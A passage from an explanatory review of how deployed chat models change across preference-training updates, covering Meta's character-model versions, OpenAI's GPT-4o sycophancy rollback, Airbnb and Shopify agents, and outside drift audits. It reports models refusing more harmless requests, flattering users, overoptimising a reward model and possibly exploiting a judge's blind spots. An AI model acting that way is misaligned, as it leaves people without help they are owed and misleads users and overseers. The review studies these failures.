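5. Run DPO on a small set of pairs about safety and image generation, along with Llama 3.1's preference data.
6. Run online RL on prompts from recent traffic, with the reward model scoring the answers.

Nie and colleagues use off-policy answers in the SFT and DPO stages and the model's own answers in the RL stage. They treat DPO as a "small patch" for urgent safety and style problems, and rely mainly on RL for engagement.

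One such problem was that the model sometimes answered in English when people wrote in Hindi. The team added SFT and DPO examples drawn from these failures, and collected more preference pairs to correct the reward model's bias towards English. On a difficult test set, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%. Some replies also repeated themselves until they hit the length limit. As part of the fix, the team left the end-of-answer token out of the DPO loss. This probably helped because DPO lowers the probability of every token in a rejected answer, including the token that ends it.

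For every update, Meta ran a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic on the new version and 10% on the current one. Engagement breadth is the average share of days on which a user engages with the characters. If that share is 20% with the old version and 20.9% with the new one, breadth has risen by 4.5%. Engagement depth is the average amount of engagement over the week, counting only users who engaged at all. The table also shows how often the reward model preferred the new version's answer to the old one's, on prompts from users and on prompts from Meta's internal testing:

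| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

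Nie and colleagues report gains for seven of the eight versions. Seven versions did improve on each measure taken separately, but only six improved on both, and several of the smaller gains could be due to chance. Training also does not account for all of the gains. V9 introduced image generation, which they estimate raised breadth by 1.7%, accounting for all of V9's increase in breadth.

Engagement doesn't measure a model's ability or its benefit to users. Someone may send more messages because they enjoy talking to the character, because they are lonely, or because the character keeps misunderstanding them. A model could get worse at arithmetic, or at disagreeing with people, without any change in engagement. We have to look at other tests to learn which abilities the model lost in the updates.

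### General benchmarks across versions

Meta mixed in Llama 3.1's training data to keep the model competent at tasks that the engagement training did not target. This table shows selected scores in per cent (there are none for V15):

| Benchmark | Llama 70B | V7 | V8 | V11 | V12 | V14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 83.6 | 79.5 | 83.2 | 85.2 | 85.1 | 84.5 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 87.5 | 84.8 | 81.1 | 85.9 | 83.7 | 86.7 |
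| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 95.1 | 92.3 | 93.2 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 93.6 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 68.0 | 50.5 | 55.4 | 58.3 | 58.3 | 58.7 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 80.5 | 77.4 | 76.2 | 73.8 | 75.6 | 76.2 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 86.0 | 66.6 | 70.0 | 66.6 | 59.2 | 55.8 |

The largest losses came from initially turning Llama into a character model. V7 scored 17.5 points below Llama on MATH and 19.4 points below it on MBPP. After the launch, most scores held steady or rose, and V14 beat Llama on general knowledge.

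The exception is MBPP, which fell by 14 points between V8 and V14. It is unclear what the model lost, because HumanEval also tests short programs and V14 scored the same on it as V8. Before the launch, in V5, MBPP had also fallen by 10 points while HumanEval rose by 8.5, and MBPP recovered in the next version. The MBPP score may depend partly on something other than programming skill, such as how the model lays out its answer.

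Each version starts again from Llama 3.1, so any real loss between V8 and V14 means V14 lost more of Llama's ability during its own training. Nie and colleagues did not train a version without the Llama data, so nobody can tell how much of the stability comes from that data.

The team also tracked the model's behaviour. Between V4 and V5, the share of harmless internal requests that the model refused rose from 17.0% to 29.0%, and violations of a character's instructions rose from 17.9% to 22.2%. Violations fell below their V4 level in the next version, but refusals took until V10, more than three months after V5. Nie and colleagues describe the process as self-correcting, which seems fair for faults that the team measures, but the team can't target a loss in the next round of training if no metric covers it.

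### Fresh prompts and the change to GRPO

Preference data from this product went out of date within weeks. A reward model trained on pairs collected up to 23 September 2024 chose the better reply in 72.5% of the fixed-conversation pairs from that batch, but in only 57.2% of those from the October batch, which was not in its training data. For pairs from live chats between annotators and characters, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, which is no better than guessing.

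Adding new pairs did not make the reward model forget the old ones. After three more batches, its accuracy on the September pairs was 74.2% for fixed conversations and 64.4% for live chats. Each new reward model was trained on all the pairs collected so far, so this is joint rather than sequential training. Nie and colleagues also credit keeping their annotation guidelines nearly constant. If the guidelines had changed direction, the new pairs would have conflicted with the old ones.

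They tested the value of fresh prompts by running RL twice from the same checkpoint, once with prompts from the latest model's traffic (near-policy prompts) and once with prompts from earlier versions' traffic. In an A/B test, the near-policy prompts led to 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. The answers were on-policy in both runs, so the difference came from the prompts. The older prompts may have done worse because they contained replies from earlier versions, or because people had started asking about different things. The experiment does not separate these two explanations. The paper also gives no benchmark scores for the two models, so it does not show which kind of prompt better preserves old abilities.

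Fresh prompts can also pass on habits from earlier versions of the model. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text the reward model saw, so that it could not reward them, but the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of RL. They conclude that the model was copying the style of the earlier turns in the prompts. In a deployed system, earlier versions of the model wrote those turns, so a habit can persist through the conversation logs even when training restarts from Llama. The team now removes such patterns from the prompts.

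For the RL stage, Meta first used online DPO, which applies the DPO loss to fresh answers from the current model. It later moved to GRPO. In an A/B test of two models trained from the same checkpoint on the same data, the GRPO model had 1.52% more breadth. Nie and colleagues suggest that GRPO learns more because it uses the score of every sampled answer. They give no figure for depth or forgetting, and they say other design choices can matter more than the loss.

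### The failure of version 12

V12 did better than any other version on the reward model's scores for user prompts, winning 70.7% of comparisons with its predecessor. Yet breadth hardly changed, and depth fell by 2.9% (95% confidence interval roughly −5.6% to −0.2%). On internal prompts, the reward model scored V12 above its predecessor in only 43.7% of comparisons.

A fall in depth can be misleading, because the measure leaves out people who didn't engage. Suppose 100 people send 50 messages each, and a new version also attracts ten people who send five each. Average depth falls from 50 to about 46, even though nobody sends fewer messages. But V12 barely increased the number of engagement days, so this probably doesn't explain its result.

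Nie and colleagues blame overfitting to the reward model (reward overoptimisation). Results from the other seven versions support this explanation. Among those versions, a higher win rate on user prompts mostly went with a larger gain in breadth, up to V14's 8.8% gain at a win rate of 68.1%. At a win rate of 70.7%, the gain disappeared. Wolf and colleagues found a similar reversal in their simulations, where raising the reward model's score too far lowered the true reward.

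Forgetting fits the evidence less well than too much optimisation against a flawed score. V12 started from Llama rather than V11, and most of its benchmark scores were within two points of V11's. The exceptions were IFEval, which fell by 2.2 points, and MBPP, which fell by 7.4. V12 regressed on internal prompts, but replaying older data might not have helped if overoptimisation was the cause. The team could have checked by giving users an earlier checkpoint from the same RL run. If that checkpoint had done better, the case for overoptimisation would be much stronger.

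The paper also hints at a more specific cause. Meta had trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. The team decided to use these predictions only to select SFT answers, not as a reward in RL, and cited the failure of "the V12 experiment" as one reason. It had found that people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and goodbyes are common, so a model rewarded for predicted thumbs-up can learn to flatter. Elsewhere the paper attributes V12's failure to its heavy use of emojis, but its figures show emojis in 16.7% of V12's replies, barely more than V11's 15.9% and well below V1's 27.8%.

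After V12, the team set a limit of 65% on the reward model's win rate, with 60% as the ideal. The evidence for the 65% limit is weak. V11 and V14 both exceeded it on user prompts, and they brought the two largest gains in breadth. V14 came after the limit was set, although the paper says the limit was respected. A large gap between the two win rates may be a better warning sign. The gap was 27 points for V12 and no more than 11 for any other deployed version, but with only one failure, this could be a coincidence.

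### OpenAI's rollback of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, user feedback contributed to a much more public failure. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, it was clear the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

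OpenAI trained the update with RL rather than DPO. It runs SFT on a pre-trained model, then RL with several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second account, a few days later, said that the update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One of these changes added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

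A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer one point below a plain one, while users' ratings score it one point above. The model initially gives each answer half the time, and $\beta$ is 0.5. If only the main reward counts, the ideal solution described earlier flatters 12% of the time. With weights of 0.7 on the main reward and 0.3 on the ratings, flattery rises to 31%. The main reward still scores the flattering answer one point lower, but it has less influence on the total.

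On this account, the model disagreed less because the mixture of rewards had changed, not because it had forgotten how to disagree, so old training examples alone would not have restored the balance. This is OpenAI's own diagnosis, which it called an "early assessment". Outsiders cannot check it because the company published neither the weights of its reward signals nor a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs ratings.

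The review before release had produced mixed signals:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Expert testers | Some said the behaviour felt slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI released the model because users responded well to it, and later called that the wrong decision. The A/B test measured users' approval through ratings and similar signals. Approval was close to what the new reward had trained the model to get, so the test was poorly suited to showing that the reward was wrong.

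OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and give more weight to testers' observations and users' long-term satisfaction. None of these changes is specifically meant to preserve old abilities, but being able to block a release over a vague complaint might also catch losses that no benchmark covers.

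### Business assistants at Airbnb and Shopify

Two companies have described updating narrower systems, and one of them measured the effect of keeping old data. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that suggests replies for Airbnb's customer-support staff to use. Forty staff members compared pairs of suggestions while handling more than 5,000 real customer cases, and recorded whether they used one and which help documents were relevant. Airbnb then trained its language model on equal parts of new and earlier data, using ORPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model.

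Staff preferred the updated system's replies in 60% of comparisons and the old system's in 33%, and they used the updated system's suggestions 4.5% more often. Training on mixed data did better on old abilities than training on new data alone. When both started from the previous checkpoint, mixed data gave 8% higher precision on historical cases and 4% higher precision on recent ones. Precision is the share of the eight top-ranked help documents that were relevant.

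Adding old data improved results on recent cases too, which suggests that a larger or more varied dataset helped in general. Preventing forgetting would be expected to make little difference to those cases. The extra gain on old cases is modest evidence that the old data reduced forgetting. But that gain comes from the models that find documents, and Zhao and colleagues give no matching figure for the model that writes replies. They also report no tests of general knowledge or safety.

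They observed one trade-off in the writing. Training on the replies that staff clearly preferred raised the helpfulness score from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered citation accuracy from 0.123 to 0.109. Staff evidently liked some replies that cited the wrong documents. When they kept only preferred replies that staff had used, citation accuracy rose to 0.137 and helpfulness was 0.718. In this case, a better rule for choosing pairs reversed the loss in citation accuracy without any special method for preventing forgetting.

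Shopify, which runs software for online shops, updates its GraphQL agent every day. The agent answers merchants' questions, such as which products are nearly sold out, by writing database queries. When an automated judge gives a conversation a low score, a group of stronger models critiques the conversation and writes a hint. The system replays the conversation with the hint and keeps the result if it now passes the judge. Human experts correct the cases that still fail. Each update runs SFT on all the conversations collected so far, then GRPO with the judge's score as the reward.

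Shopify says that training on old and new examples together limits catastrophic forgetting, but it cites outside research for this and gives no measurements of its own. It reports that the agent outperforms the large general models it replaced, and estimates that the agent costs about $1 million a year to run instead of $27 million. An agent with one narrow task also has less to forget than a general assistant, because it could lose unrelated abilities, such as writing poetry, without merchants noticing.

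The judge supplies both the reward and the main measure of quality. *Model Optimization Flywheel*, a talk by McNamara, Mazza-Anthony and Sun at a machine-learning conference in July 2026, described such judges as the standard measure for regressions in production too. A model that learns to exploit the judge's blind spots would then appear to be improving. Shopify sensibly recommends checking whether the judge's scores would have predicted the outcomes of past A/B tests, and deliberately making one behaviour worse to see whether the matching score falls. Other developers could use the second check to find out whether their tests for forgetting would detect a loss.

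### Learning from logged conversations

Most users never rate an answer, but many react to it in their next message. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use these reactions to train a model. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the model answers yes and then explains itself, and the user complains. The method shows the model that complaint and asks how likely it would have been to write each token of its answer had it known. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model gives the answer's $i$-th token without the complaint, and $q_i$ the probability that it gives the same token with the complaint in view. The training signal is

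$$A_i = \log q_i - \log p_i.$$

The model assigns the explanation a lower probability once it has seen the complaint, so $A_i$ is negative for those tokens and training makes them less likely. If the user just changes the subject, the signal is close to zero. This method is a form of SDPO, the self-distillation method that caused severe forgetting in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four open models on about 14,000 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. The answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so they were off-policy. To see whether the method was just copying those answers, they also ran ordinary SFT on them with the smallest model, Qwen3-4B:

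| Test | Qwen3-4B before | After SDPO | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 37.9 | 46.1 | 18.9 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 81.9 | 83.2 | 73.2 |
| Mathematics and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | 9.0 | 7.8 | 3.1 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 58.1 | 58.0 | 51.2 |

The same off-policy answers did considerable harm when used for SFT and very little when used for SDPO. SFT imitates every answer, including those from older and weaker models that users had complained about, whereas SDPO uses the answers as material to criticise. The larger Qwen3-8B improved on all the tests in the main comparison, and its scores on three further tests of knowledge and common sense did not change measurably. When it was trained on a random sample of conversations instead of ones selected for useful feedback, its mathematics and coding score fell by 0.6 points.

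The model may have forgotten little here because training changed it only slightly. It had one stage of training, a low learning rate and a weak signal from many of the messages, and most of its gains were small. The SDPO runs by Wang and colleagues, which this result seems to contradict, taught four subjects in sequence and changed the model a great deal.

A second experiment came closer to repeated updates by training a single model on three preferences of a simulated user, one after another, with 500 interactions for each. The profiles included a dislike of emojis, empty praise and heavy formatting. The model still followed the earlier preferences at the end, but all three favour plainer answers, so later training may have reinforced the earlier preferences. In a separate test, the simulated user reversed its preferences after 250 interactions, and the model quickly reversed its behaviour.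 This is desirable when a person has changed their mind, but it could also let someone talk the model out of refusing. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn of this risk, but their benchmarks do not include refusals. They also worked with logs and simulations, so no real users talked to the updated models.

### Outside tests of successive versions

People outside a company can compare versions of its model by sending the same questions to each. The best-known study of this kind, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task. GPT-4 also answered fewer sensitive questions, made more formatting mistakes when writing code, and followed instructions less well, but it improved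 on questions that require combining several facts.

A change in behaviour does not necessarily mean a loss of ability. If half the numbers in a test are prime, a model that calls every number composite scores 50%. A model could therefore drop from 84% to 51% because its default guess has changed, even if its arithmetic is no worse. A correct program also fails an automatic test if the model adds text around it that the computer can't run. And a company may have intended its model to answer fewer sensitive questions. To show lost ability, a tester would have to try several wordings, ask for step-by-step working, and accept a correct answer in any format.

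The reply has limits too, because software that depends on receiving bare code breaks whatever the reason for the change. The study shows convincingly that a model can change while its name stays the same, but not that preference training was responsible, since the company may have changed other things between March and June.

More recent audits have looked at conduct as well as accuracy. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports tests of how chatbots behave in long conversations with people who may be losing touch with reality. The researchers ran the SpiralBench test on GPT-5 through OpenAI's API in October 2025 and compared their results with those SpiralBench's makers had obtained in August. Harmful behaviours such as sycophancy had outnumbered helpful ones such as pushback by about ten to one in August, but helpful behaviours outnumbered harmful ones by about the same ratio in October.

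Different teams ran the August and October tests, so a difference in procedure might explain the reversal, but GPT-4o's results were roughly the same in both months, which makes that less likely. The change was an improvement, but it also shows that a two-month-old test may no longer describe the model people are using. In the ordinary chat window, GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn, so results from the programming interface may not apply to what most people see.

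Kaplan (2026) reviews studies of this kind in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* and objects that none of them reports how small a change it could detect. In the 2023 study, answers from the same version differed on 2.8% of questions in one case and 7.0% in another, so some apparent negative flips may not be caused by an update. Kaplan proposes first comparing two samples from the same model, to measure how much they differ when nothing has changed, and then testing models with deliberately induced changes of known strength.

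He tried this on two small open models, which he trained on medical advice containing different shares of subtly harmful answers. With a modest number of questions, the method could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, it behaved like a model trained only on correct advice even when three-quarters of its training advice had been harmful, and a difference appeared only at 90%. With reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share rose. These were SFT experiments rather than updates by a provider, but they show how an audit could miss a considerable change. A tester who used only the reasoning mode would have reported no change, while a customer who switched reasoning off to save money would have encountered the worse behaviour.
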